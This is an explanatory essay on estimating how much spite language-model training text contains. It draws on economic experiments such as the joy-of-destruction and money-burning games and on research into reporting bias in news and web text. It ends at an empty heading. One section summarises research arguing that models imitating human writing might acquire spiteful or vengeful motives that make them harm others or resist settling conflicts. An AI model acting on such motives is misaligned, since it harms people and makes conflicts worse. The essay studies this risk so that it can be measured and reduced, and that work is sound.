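# How much spite is in language-model training text, and what human behaviour can tell us about it

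## What is spite, and why ask how much of it is in training text?

Spite is wanting someone else to suffer a loss for its own sake. A man acts from spite when he poisons a neighbour's tree that does him no harm, or bids up the price of a painting he has no hope of winning. Economists and psychologists mostly study spite by giving people the chance to destroy a stranger's money and seeing whether they do.

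Spite has also come up in research on artificial intelligence. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous amount of human writing. In it, people describe feuds and betrayals, wish each other ill, and sometimes write to hurt. A model that learns to continue such text might pick up some of the disposition behind it. How worrying that is depends partly on how much spite the text contains, which research on human spite may help estimate.

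### The act and the motive

Economists judge spite by what a person does. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies and counted any act that reduces another player's income with no prospect of money in return. They call this antisocial behaviour and treat spite as one possible cause of it. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, point out that standard definitions of spite also require the actor to pay a cost, whereas many experiments let people destroy for free. By contrast, the agents in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025), a theoretical paper on auctions, maximise their own payoff first and harm others only when doing so doesn't reduce it. The difference matters for text because an anonymous insult takes its writer a few seconds, so a definition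 that requires a real sacrifice would exclude most written nastiness.

The usual laboratory test is the joy-of-destruction game, which Abbink and Sadrieh introduced in 2009. Two strangers start with equal amounts, and each decides whether to destroy some of the other's money. The design removes the ordinary reasons for harm, as Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, explain. Destroying earns nothing, nobody has done wrong, the equal start leaves no inequality to correct, and anonymity leaves no status to win. They write a player's utility (a number for how much the player likes an outcome) as

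$$U_i = (E_i - c_i d_i - \delta_j d_j) + s(\pi_i, \pi_j) + \alpha_i d_i + \beta_i \delta_i d_i + r_i(d_j)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if player $i$ destroys and 0 if not. The bracket is the money $i$ ends up with: the starting amount $E_i$, minus the cost $c_i$ of destroying, minus whatever amount $\delta_j$ the other player destroys. The term $s$ covers how $i$ feels about the two final payoffs, $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, side by side. Then come pleasure in the act itself ($\alpha_i$), pleasure per unit of damage ($\beta_i$), and the urge to hit back at someone who has struck or seems about to ($r_i$). Writing $\Delta s$ for the change that destruction makes to $s$, player $i$ destroys when

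$$\alpha_i + \beta_i \delta_i + r_i(d_j) + \Delta s > c_i$$

An experimenter sees only that the left side exceeded the right. Spite in the strict sense is $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but a player who expects an attack may destroy out of fear, so the two-sided game does not isolate pleasure in harm as well as its name suggests. Jeon and Mago discuss this problem and point to versions in which only one player can destroy.

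The comparison term $s$ also causes problems. *Spite and Development* (Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade, 2008) defines spite as the desire to lower another's payoff merely to raise one's own relative payoff. It cites an experiment in which some players who gave nothing to a common pool paid to punish players who had given, which researchers call antisocial punishment. They did this when each dollar they spent took more than a dollar from the target, but not when it took exactly a dollar and so could not widen the gap between their payoffs. These players apparently wanted the other's loss as a way of getting ahead.

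Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with large-scale suffering from advanced AI, start from the motive. An agent, meaning a person or machine that pursues goals, is spiteful if at least under some conditions it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". They give three examples:

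- Generalized spite is a taste for frustrating others' preferences in general.
- Vengefulness, or retributivism, is a taste for harming those who seem to have done wrong.
- Group-specific spite is a taste for harming members of a particular group.

Macé and his co-authors write in their notes on human behaviour that an unconditional preference for seriously harming others is rare, but a preference for punishing perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous. Preferences for harming outsiders are more common than the unconditional kind and seem to have played a large part in historical genocides. If this is even roughly right, any figure for "spite" will depend heavily on whether it includes vengefulness.

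The two approaches also classify some cases differently. Someone who sabotages a colleague to win a promotion, and relishes the colleague's misery, has the motive but fails the economists' test because he gains. The frightened player in the joy-of-destruction game passes that test but lacks the motive.

### Revenge and deterrence

Punishment can look like spite because both hurt someone. Watson and his co-authors distinguish them by purpose. A punisher harms someone to change their later behaviour, while a spiteful person wants the harm for its own sake. They illustrate this with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen, which resembles punishment. Capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more food, regardless of how it got the food.

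Vengefulness is harder to place. The avenger cares that the target did wrong, as a punisher does, but wants the harm whether or not it does any good. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated vengefulness from deterrence by letting people punish someone who would never find out. In their game, which they ran in Zurich, a player entrusted money to a trustee, who could return half of what he received, a quarter, or nothing. The player could then spend up to five Swiss francs on punishment, and each franc took two from the trustee. In open rounds the trustee learned of the punishment. In hidden rounds he did not, and the experimenters arranged the payoffs so that he could not work it out. In a further set of rounds a computer chose how much to return, so the trustee was not to blame. Each motive predicts a different pattern:

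| Motive | Trustee learns of punishment | Trustee never learns | Computer chose the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Punish unfair returns more | No difference | No difference |
| Retribution | Punish unfair returns more | Punish unfair returns more | No difference |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | Punish unfair returns more | Punish unfair returns more | Punish unfair returns more |

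The 111 men in the punisher role punished unfair trustees more than fair ones, even in hidden rounds. They also punished more when the trustee had made the choice than when the computer had. This is evidence of a taste for retribution distinct from both deterrence and general spite. They punished more in open rounds than in hidden ones, so they also cared about sending a message.

Two other works suggest that such clean separation is unusual outside a design like this one. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reviewed laboratory and real-world evidence and concluded that people often punish to equalise payoffs or come out ahead, not to reform anyone. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, found that two sorts of people reject unfair offers. They can't be told apart by the rejection alone, but one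 sort also punishes people who break norms against third parties and behaves generously in other games, while the other does not punish on behalf of third parties and behaves selfishly.

Asking people for their reasons does not settle the matter. On a five-point scale, the Zurich punishers rated retribution as a reason for their choices at 1.75 on average and deterrence at 3.06. Their deterrence ratings correlated with what they had done (0.42), but their retribution ratings did not (0.02). A questionnaire after one laboratory game is weak evidence about what people write elsewhere, but it gives some reason to doubt a writer who says he only wanted to teach someone a lesson.

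### How a model learns from text

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. They first collect a training corpus, a body of text that may include web pages, books, forum threads and computer code, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over a corpus of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the quantity that training pushes down is

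$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual token. (In practice the model looks back over a limited stretch.) Nothing in the formula distinguishes kind text from cruel text. Predicting a vindictive letter well lowers $L$ just as predicting a recipe does.

The result is a text predictor, which will continue a threat as readily as a thank-you note. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant with a chosen character. They typically train it on examples of good answers, then reward the answers that human raters or other programs score highly.

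Developers who want less hostility in the corpus often use a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or aggressive. Researchers train it to predict people's ratings of a large number of comments. Developers can then drop pages that score above some threshold, and researchers can count them. But the score predicts readers' reactions, so it doesn't measure spite, which depends on motive. An exchange in which two friends swear at each other in fun may score high. The sentence "He waited until she had finished the quilt, then cut it to pieces" contains no rude words and would probably score low.

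### The reason for the question

Macé and his co-authors worry about spite in AI systems for two reasons. First, a spiteful agent has less reason to settle a conflict, because it counts some of its opponent's loss as its own gain. If each side would lose 10 points in a fight, an agent that counts half of its opponent's loss this way would see a net loss of only 5. Second, a spiteful agent may value harm for its own sake and set out to cause it.

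They describe several ways in which training could produce a spiteful agent. Spite might be useful as a commitment, because others give way to an agent that will fight at a loss. It might be rewarded directly in training where one agent's score depends on beating the rest. It might arise by accident, when a system wrongly applies what it learned to new situations. The last route, imitation, is the one that concerns text. If a system learns by copying a person who often retaliates even when retaliation brings no benefit, training may give it a desire to hurt people who cross it, because that is a simple motive that would reproduce the behaviour. They therefore suggest, in an appendix, that learning more about human spite might reveal spiteful tendencies in the data that people provide, but the report examines no corpus and does not estimate how much spite such data contains. One remedy it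 lists is filtering the data that systems are to imitate, and how much that could achieve depends partly on how much spite there is to remove.

Others have since made related arguments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that a model that learns to continue human text should pick up malicious behaviour along with language and reasoning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names vengefulness as a trait that models may take from human data and that may worsen conflict. Its evidence for bias about sex and ethnicity comes from measurements of models, but its evidence for vengefulness comes from studies of human revenge.

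A corpus has millions of authors, some vindictive and some mild, and a model learns to predict each of them in the appropriate context. This makes it able to write as a spiteful person would, but the imitation argument doesn't establish whether the assistant will also be inclined to act that way after post-training. Finding out requires experiments on models.

### Described, wished and enacted spite

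Text can also carry spite in different ways, and imitating each would produce something different:

- Described spite tells of a spiteful act: "He waited until she had finished the quilt, then cut it to pieces."
- Wished spite voices a desire for someone's loss: "I hope his shop burns down and he has to watch."
- Enacted spite is itself an attack, such as a message to a classmate that reads "Nobody missed you at the party, and nobody ever will."

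The worry about imitation applies most directly to enacted spite, because writing the message is itself the spiteful act, so a model that reproduces it has attacked someone. Reproducing the sentence about the quilt only tells a story, and stories often condemn the spiteful person. Wished spite is closest to the motive that Macé and his co-authors define, though a wish need not lead to action.

One passage can belong to more than one of these. In Uttar Pradesh, Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade let an onlooker pay to take money from a player called B, and many did so even when B had shared fairly with his partner. Their reasons included "I want B to lose" and "I want to bring down B". The payment was a spiteful act and the remarks express a spiteful wish, but they are quoted in a World Bank paper whose purpose is to describe. A model receives the same tokens whether a remark is made in spite or quoted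 in a study, and only the surrounding text distinguishes the two.

### People, acts, documents and tokens

The answer to "how much spite" depends on the unit being counted. In an invented forum of 100 members, each member gets ten chances to harm another with no gain to themselves. Fifteen members do so once and five do so every time, so 20% of the members have been spiteful, but only 65 of the 1,000 choices were, or 6.5%. The members also write 1,000 posts, of which 30 are spiteful: twenty insults of 15 tokens each and ten revenge stories of 1,000 tokens each. Spiteful posts are therefore 3% of the documents, but if the other 970 posts average 100 tokens, they contain 9.6% of the tokens. Without the ten stories, those shares would fall to 2% of the documents and 0.3% of the tokens.

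Real data diverge in the same way. Karakostas and his co-authors found that participants destroyed something in about 30% of cases but destroyed only 20% of what they could have, so the result depends on whether acts are weighted by damage. We also can't tell from a rate per act how many people are responsible, since 30% could mean that everyone is spiteful now and then or that a minority always is. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others at no cost and with no risk that the victim would notice. Most participants behaved consistently, and most either did no harm or did as much as they could. If spite outside the laboratory is concentrated in the same way, its share of a corpus will depend on how much spiteful people write and how much everyone else writes about them.

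The experiments count people and acts, filters usually keep or drop whole documents, and the training formula above averages over tokens. A long revenge novel therefore counts thousands of times more in training than a one-line insult, even though each may be a single document.

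## How far does the frequency of an act in text depart from its frequency in life?

An experimenter can count every spiteful choice made in a laboratory, but a corpus contains only what people chose to write down. Researchers call the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it reporting bias. *Express Your Doubts* (2025), a paper on how to interpret language models' probabilities, points out that someone's reports of coin tosses will match the coin if they report every toss. The reports will overstate heads if the person reports heads more readily than tails. We can infer little about text from a base rate for spite until we know roughly how large the reporting bias is.

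### Murder, hugs and breathing

The best-known counts come from *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013). Researchers who built stores of common-sense knowledge by running programs over large amounts of text often assumed that whatever people write most often is most typical of the world. Gordon and Van Durme tested that assumption with two sources. The first was a Google data set that counts short word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The second was a set of 73 million distinct general claims, such as "A person may hug a person", which a program called Knext produced by parsing sentences from news articles, blogs, Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books and other sources.

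| Word or phrase | Count in web text | Times Knext extracted a matching claim |
|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 | 179,395 |
| spoke | 11,577,917 | 372,042 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

"Murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed" and nearly five times as often as "hugged". Nobody knows how many hugs there are for each murder, but there are surely far more than a thousand. Even if there were only a thousand, people would write "murdered" about 4,700 times as often per murder as they write "hugged" per hug.

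These are word counts, so they include murders in novels and figurative uses such as "murdered a song". The ranking also differs between the two columns, since murder is ahead of breathing in the word counts but behind it in the claims Knext extracted. Gordon and Van Durme attribute this at least partly to filtering. The program discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim, a rule that has nothing to do with violence.

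They give two general reasons for the bias. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Nobody mentions a man with two legs, because the listener assumes them. The other is that people write about what interests them. From these Gordon and Van Durme derive several hypotheses, which they illustrate but don't test:

- People seldom state what everyone expects. They mention a blue pencil more readily than a yellow one.
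- People do report expected things that they care about. A report on a forest fire will give the number of homes lost but probably not the number of chipmunks.
- People leave out trivial things even when they are unusual, such as a scratch on someone's left arm.
- The bias varies by genre. A sports page over-reports matches, and a celebrity magazine over-reports something else.

They add that some knowledge is so basic that people hardly ever state it, for instance that nobody can walk through a wall.

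Under these hypotheses, spite could be either more or less common in text than in life. If a man burns his brother's wedding suit on the morning of the wedding, the family will tell the story for decades, because it is unexpected and everyone involved cares about it. If a clerk sends a customer to the wrong queue because he dislikes her face, that is also unexpected, but probably matters too little for anyone to write down.

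Collecting more text doesn't solve the problem, because if people write in the same proportions, a corpus ten times larger contains ten times as much of everything. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports an example from LAION, a very large collection of captioned images from the web. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions, while only 0.2% of the data bears on temporal reasoning, such as whether a picture was taken before or after a game, because people rarely mention this in captions.

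### Mentions per crash

Crashes are easier to check than hugs because governments count them. Gordon and Van Durme compared American transport statistics for 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" occur in the web text. For each type of transport, they divided mentions by crashes, then divided the result by the figure for cars to get a reporting ratio, $R$.

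| Vehicle | Crashes in 2006 | Mentions | Mentions per crash | R against cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 | 18,000 |

The crashes counted in this table happened in one country in one year, while the web text may mention crashes from any country and any decade, as well as crashes in films. If this mismatch inflated all three rows equally, $R$ would not change. But people write about a famous air disaster for half a century and forget most car crashes within weeks, so the figure for aeroplanes is probably too high. The count of 83 also looks too low to include small private planes, and leaving them out would raise the figure further. These problems affect the motorcycle figure less, and it still shows a sevenfold difference in how much people write about two kinds of road crash.

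### From acts to text

With a reporting ratio, we can turn a share of acts into a share of text. Suppose people make $N$ choices in which they could harm someone, and a share $a$ of those choices is spiteful. People write on average $w_s$ tokens about each spiteful act and $w_o$ tokens about each other act, so $R = w_s / w_o$. Developers then filter the text. A share $k_s$ of the text about spiteful acts survives, and a share $k_o$ of the rest, and the ratio of these survival rates is $K = k_s / k_o$. The corpus ends up with $aN w_s k_s$ tokens about spiteful acts and $(1-a)N w_o k_o$ tokens about other acts. If $q$ is the spiteful share of this text, dividing one amount by the other gives

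$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{a N w_s k_s}{(1-a) N w_o k_o} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times R \times K$$

The left side is the odds of spiteful text, which is the ratio of spiteful text to other text. A share of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The formula uses odds because shares can't exceed 100%. Multiplying a share of 1% by 18,000 would give 18,000%, but multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 18,000 gives about 182 to 1, or a share of 99.5%.

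To show how much depends on $R$, the table uses a value of 1% for $a$, an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic and not an estimate of how spiteful people are. The last column shows the results if filters remove half of the spiteful text and none of the rest.

| R | Spiteful share of text, no filtering (K = 1) | Spiteful share of text, K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
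| 7 | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| 18,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% |

The same 1% of acts could therefore fill almost none of the text or nearly all of it. A tenfold error in $R$ distorts the estimate exactly as much as a tenfold error in the odds of a spiteful act, and the values of $R$ in the crash table differ by more than a factor of a thousand. Better experiments on spite would do little to reduce the uncertainty in $R$. When $K$ is 0.5, filtering always halves the odds of spiteful text, but it barely changes the share when spiteful text heavily outweighs the rest.

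The share $q$ covers only text about choices in which someone could have been spiteful, but a corpus also contains recipes, computer code and tables of football results. If a tenth of the corpus concerns such choices, a $q$ of 9.2% means that about 0.9% of the whole corpus describes spite.

Second, the formula deals with described spite. A cruel message to a classmate is enacted spite. It is already text, so it can enter a corpus without anyone reporting it. For acts of this kind, $R$ before filtering depends only on how long hostile messages are compared with friendly ones and on how many of each end up where developers collect text. The news counts that follow give no evidence about either.

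### Crime stories and crime records

Crime is closer to spite than a crash is, and police forces keep records with which researchers can compare the news. Dailey and Wenger (2016), in *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting*, read six American daily newspapers for March 2014. They chose papers from places with the highest and lowest crime rates for their size, including Detroit, El Paso and Flint, and set the number of local stories about each crime beside FBI figures for the same areas. Adding up the six papers gives the following totals, with $R$ worked out against burglary and theft:

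| Crime | Stories | Recorded crimes per month | Stories per 100 crimes | R against burglary and theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 64 | 46 | 139 | 237 |
| Arson | 9 | 92 | 9.8 | 17 |
| Rape | 12 | 210 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Robbery | 27 | 891 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Aggravated assault | 33 | 1,863 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Burglary and theft, including vehicles | 54 | 9,187 | 0.6 | 1 |

$R$ for murder is about 126 relative to all the other crimes in the table combined. If spite had the same reporting ratio and made up 1% of acts, it would make up 56% of the text.

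Burglary and theft are a useful comparison because thieves usually steal for gain. Arson destroys property, often with no profit to the arsonist, so it is perhaps the closest crime in the table to spite as economists define it. At arson's ratio of 17, 1% of acts would become about 14% of text. But some people burn buildings for the insurance, and the ratio is based on only nine stories, six of them in the *Detroit Free Press*, so a few more or fewer would change it a good deal.

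The murder figure has a different weakness. El Paso averaged one murder a month, yet the *El Paso Times* ran 14 stories about murder, so some killings must have been covered more than once or happened well before March. The FBI figures are also yearly totals divided by twelve, and those for Camden, New Jersey, are from 2011.

Police records also miss many crimes. A crime enters them only if somebody reports it and an officer then decides to record it, as *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of the reports. People are less likely to report a stolen bicycle than a murder, so the true $R$ for murder is probably higher than the 126 calculated from police records. If police learned of every murder but only half of the other crimes, $R$ would be about 250.

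Counts from other cities show how much the ratio depends on the place and on how broadly one defines the crime. In *News media coverage and the epidemiology of homicide*, Sorenson, Manz and Berk (1998) found 2,782 homicide stories in the *Los Angeles Times* for 9,442 homicides in the county between 1990 and 1994, or 0.3 stories per killing, against 1.4 in the six dailies. In New Orleans, according to EBSCO's *Media Coverage of Criminal Justice*, murder and robbery together made up 45% of newspapers' crime items and 12% of crimes. Converting both shares to odds and dividing gives an $R$ of only 6, presumably in part because robbery is much more common than murder and gets less coverage per case.

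Two outlets can cover the same city's crimes in different proportions. O'Hear's *Violent Crime And Media Coverage In One City* (2020) followed a daily newspaper and an internet news site for a year and found that homicide took up 61% of the coverage in one and 27% in the other. Since the city's crimes were the same for both, the base rate cancels out of the comparison, and the first outlet's $R$ must have been about four times the second's. This fits Gordon and Van Durme's hypothesis about genre. It also means that a corpus's reporting ratio is an average that changes with the mixture of sources.

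Terrorism has the highest ratios. The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death* describes a study in which Isch searched 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, which makes $R$ about 11,600. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) reports that terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage in 2023 was over 18,000 times its share of deaths, and homicide's was 43 times. These are ratios of shares, so they can't go straight into the formula.

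For homicide, the difference between the ratio of shares and the ratio of odds is large enough to matter. Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) reports that homicide accounted for 52% of the Fox News coverage in the same analysis but less than 1% of deaths. The ratio of shares is therefore at least 52, and the ratio of odds is at least 107. Acisu's methods note of the same title (2025) shows that the search for homicide also caught articles about assaults, shootings and stabbings, which many victims survive. This further inflates both ratios.

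None of these ratios isolates spite, because people also kill for money, from fear and in drunken quarrels. Two studies offer evidence on whether the motive itself attracts coverage, but they suggest different answers. *Newspaper reporting and the public construction of homicide* (2004) examined how three British national papers covered 2,685 homicides in England and Wales between 1993 and 1997. Sexual killings and apparently motiveless ones were more likely to be reported. A killing with no visible gain for the killer may look like spite, so this finding suggests that $R$ is higher for spiteful killings than for killings in general.

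By contrast, *Reporting the Unreported* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Yeh and colleagues, 2019) found significantly fewer local news reports per recorded crime for hate crimes than for homicides or kidnappings. The researchers trained a program to find reports of all three in some 370,000 American articles, then divided the number of reports by the number of crimes in FBI records for 159 cities. But many hate crimes are acts of vandalism or assault, so the severity of the crime may explain the result better than the motive does. The study did not compare hateful vandalism with ordinary vandalism, which would have been more informative. The program was also unreliable. When the researchers checked 658 supposed hate crimes in cities missing from the FBI data, only 315 were real.

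### Spite that nobody writes about

Murder is a poor guide to most spite, because the typical spiteful act is probably closer to what happens in a joy-of-destruction game, where someone loses a few dollars. Gordon and Van Durme's hypothesis about trivial facts implies that people will rarely write about such losses, even when the behaviour is odd. Someone might write one irritated message about a neighbour who parks badly on purpose, and nothing about a colleague who pretends to forget to pass on a phone call.

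Other acts go unreported because the people who commit them hide them. In Kimbrough and Reiss's experiment, the victims could not tell that anyone had harmed them, so only the culprits could have reported it. Outside the laboratory, a referee who rejects a rival's paper out of malice has good reason to give a technical objection instead of his real motive. His review then looks like ordinary criticism, and neither a reader nor a classifier could count it as spite.

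Reporters also have difficulty establishing the motives for serious crimes. *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Intrafamilial Child and Adolescent Homicides in Greece*, which drew on news websites, warns that reported motives can be oversimplified or distorted. Parents who kill their children rarely express clear motives, and journalists may not know what others have concealed. A spiteful act can therefore appear in a corpus without an explanation.

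The base rate and the reporting ratio in the formula must therefore describe the same kind of act. A base rate from a money game, for example, should not be combined with a reporting ratio for murder. If spite comes in several kinds, $R$ is an average over them, weighted by how common each kind is.

Suppose that 99% of spiteful acts are petty and have an $R$ of 0.1, because people write about them a tenth as much as about other acts. The remaining 1% are serious and have an $R$ of 100. The average is then

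$$R = 0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 100 \approx 1.1$$

In an invented example, 1% of all acts are spiteful, and one spiteful act in a hundred is serious. About 1.1% of the text describes spite, but 91% of that text is about the serious acts. A corpus could therefore contain about the right amount of spite and still give a badly distorted picture of what spite is usually like.

Some unreported behaviour still leaves indirect traces in text. People may say that Bob hasn't slept in two days, but they seldom say that he hasn't slept in two hours, so these remarks show how often they expect people to sleep. In *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, Gordon and Schubert used such patterns to estimate whether people do things daily, weekly or less often. Two judges rated 200 of the results from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree), giving averages of 2.45 and 2.46. Always guessing "daily"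 averaged 3.06 and 3.51.

A remark such as "She got through the whole dinner without insulting anyone" carries similar information about spite. However, the method assigns frequencies only to things people do regularly, such as driving a taxi. It leaves out occasional acts, such as filing a lawsuit, and most spite is probably occasional. At best, such remarks would show what people expect of a particular guest, not a base rate for everyone.

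### Retold and invented events

One act can produce a lot of text, but the formula treats each act as producing only a little. *Media Discourse, Influence, and Reflection*, a study of suicides and homicides in long-term care, found 433 news articles about 95 cases, an average of 4.6 per case. Some appeared straight after the death, others during the investigation or trial, and others looked back later. Seven cases received no coverage until the court's judgment. When both the carer and the person in their care had died, there was no prosecution to report, so the amount of text about a killing depended partly on whether the killer survived.

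Because $R$ counts all the text per act, it should in principle include retellings. But a month of newspapers can't capture them, since the books and documentaries about a notorious poisoner may come decades later. Retellings also make the average unstable. If a thousand spiteful acts get 100 tokens each and one famous case gets ten million, that case supplies 99% of the text, and a corpus that happened to omit it would appear to contain almost no spite. Exact copies cause a related problem. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of song lyrics repeated across the web, and suggest counting only distinct mentions. That would suit someone trying to learn about the world, but a model trains on every copy that remains in the corpus.

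Invented acts don't fit into the formula at all. A murder in a novel adds tokens to the corpus but nothing to $a$, because nobody died. The same goes for spite that a writer wrongly imagines, as when a rejected applicant insists that the interviewer acted out of malice. To include such text, one has to estimate its spiteful share separately and take a weighted average. Say that real acts produce text that is 9.2% spiteful, as in the earlier example with an $R$ of 10, and that a quarter of all text about how people treat each other is fiction. If 30% of that fiction concerned spite, the combined share would be

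$$0.75 \times 9.2\% + 0.25 \times 30\% = 14.4\%$$

More than half of the spiteful text would then describe things that never happened. The 30% is only an illustration, and the real figure can't be found by surveying human behaviour, because novelists can put as much spite into a plot as they like.

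## How often do people harm others for nothing when real money is at stake?

In the money-burning game, people can reduce a stranger's earnings without gaining anything themselves. *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová, 2025) uses a simple version in which two students each receive 60 Czech crowns, then about 2.30 euros, or half an hour's pay for unskilled student work. They decide at the same time whether to burn 30 crowns of the other's money, at no cost to themselves. Each player ends up with 30 crowns if the other burns and 60 if not. In many other versions the burner has to pay, for instance one coin for every five destroyed.

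Of the 300 students who played, 8.6% burned money, a lower rate than most experiments find. Across 95 studies with 24,086 participants, Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed something in 29% of opportunities (95% confidence interval 27% to 32%). That interval describes the uncertainty in the average, and single experiments fall far above and below it. The team advises readers to look at the rates for particular games rather than the average.

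The highest rate, 60% of decisions, comes from vendetta games, in which two players take turns and can pay to steal from each other. The lowest, 14%, comes from social dilemmas with counter-punishment. In these, people first choose between their own interest and the group's, for example by deciding whether to contribute to a common pool, and can then punish one another and punish back. Players in both games are often retaliating, so these rates reflect vengefulness at least as much as spite. The rates may differ partly because the first game seems to be about feuding and the second about cooperating.

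Karakostas and his co-authors found that the strategy method also raises the rate of destruction. In this method, participants say in advance what they would do in every contingency, such as "if my partner burns" and "if my partner doesn't". The researchers found no sign that journals favour nasty results, and participants in published studies destroyed about 7% less than those in unpublished ones.

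Participants may also burn money because they are bored and the experiment gives them nothing else to do. According to Jeon and Mago's review of the joy-of-destruction experiments, destruction fell significantly when Müller and colleagues gave participants a parallel activity. But boredom can't fully explain the harm, because Sadrieh and Schröder tried to control for it and still found people harming each other.

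### Hidden and visible harm

*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) introduced the joy-of-destruction game in an experiment with 40 students. The students earned money by rating magazine advertisements and, after each round of work, could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings for free. In the open version, the partner learned exactly what had happened. In the hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount of up to €1.60, so the partner usually couldn't tell how much of the loss was deliberate. Students destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one.

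These are shares of decisions by a small number of people who kept the same partner for eight or ten rounds. The open version also exposed the culprit to both shame and retaliation in the next round. Abbink and Herrmann later ruled out retaliation by letting people play only once. According to Jeon and Mago, 10% of participants in that experiment destroyed money in the open version and 25.8% in the hidden one. The remaining gap looks like the effect of shame.

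But Staněk and his co-authors ran both versions with their 300 students and found no significant difference, though their experiment had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. In the meta-analysis, participants destroyed less often when other participants and the experimenters could see them, but this effect was only marginally significant, and there was no such effect when only the victim could see them. The contrast between 8.5% and nearly 40% is therefore a poor guide to how much secrecy usually matters.

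Better evidence shows that people behave worse when a group hides their individual choices. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) let 795 Slovak students pay a small amount to reduce an anonymous stranger's reward. Only 4% did so when deciding alone. The rate rose to 13% when three students each made a choice, a random draw determined which choice became the group's decision, and nobody learned whose it was. It was 7% when the three sat side by side and could see one another's choices, and 2% when they had to talk it over and agree.

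Whether they decided alone or in a group, the students were anonymous to the victim and knew that nobody would trace the harm to them. Bauer and his co-authors think that sharing responsibility makes it easier for people to do something nasty and still think well of themselves. They found the same rise in a nationally representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults, so it is not limited to students.

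Other changes can almost eliminate the behaviour. In an experiment by Blackwell and Diamond, 22% of participants destroyed money, but none of those who had hugged before the game did. Müller and colleagues brought the rate close to zero by describing the money as the group's common property. These results, which Jeon and Mago also report, make it hard to treat any one percentage as the base rate for spite.

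### Fear and anticipated attacks

Letting only one player destroy removes the fear of attack as a motive. Jeon and Mago describe four experiments of this kind, which disagree about how much harm is left:

| Experiment | Only one player can destroy | Both can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan | 0% | 77.8% |
| Simunovic and colleagues | 4% | About half |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 11% | Not compared |
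| Kessler and colleagues | 15.5% | Not compared |

The first two experiments used first-strike games, where an attack also stops the opponent from attacking, so a frightened player has a practical reason to strike. When Simunovic and colleagues also let players block the opponent's strike, most of those who had previously attacked did that instead. Nearly all the aggression in these games was therefore self-protection. Cost may explain part of the difference between the four one-sided rates, since Abbink and de Haan's participants paid to strike, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues let people destroy for free.

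In the ordinary money-burning game, both players decide at once, so burning the other player's money can't protect one's own. Researchers call the motive pre-emptive retaliation, which means punishing someone for a harm they have not yet done and may never do, and it is closer to vengefulness than to self-defence.

Abbink and Herrmann asked participants what they expected their partner to do, which allows a rough estimate of how many destroyed money without expecting an attack. In the hidden version, 56.3% of destroyers expected their partner to destroy too. The other 43.7% made up 11.3% of all participants (43.7% of the 25.8% who destroyed), close to the 11% that Chowdhury and colleagues found in a one-sided game. In the open version, 85.7% of destroyers expected an attack, which leaves only 1.4% of all participants. That may be a single person, since 85.7% is six out of seven.

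But someone who expected an attack didn't necessarily act because of it. A spiteful person may assume that everyone else is spiteful, and someone who has burned a stranger's money may like to believe that the stranger would have done the same. Excluding everyone who expected an attack could therefore leave out some people who acted out of spite.

### A few people or many?

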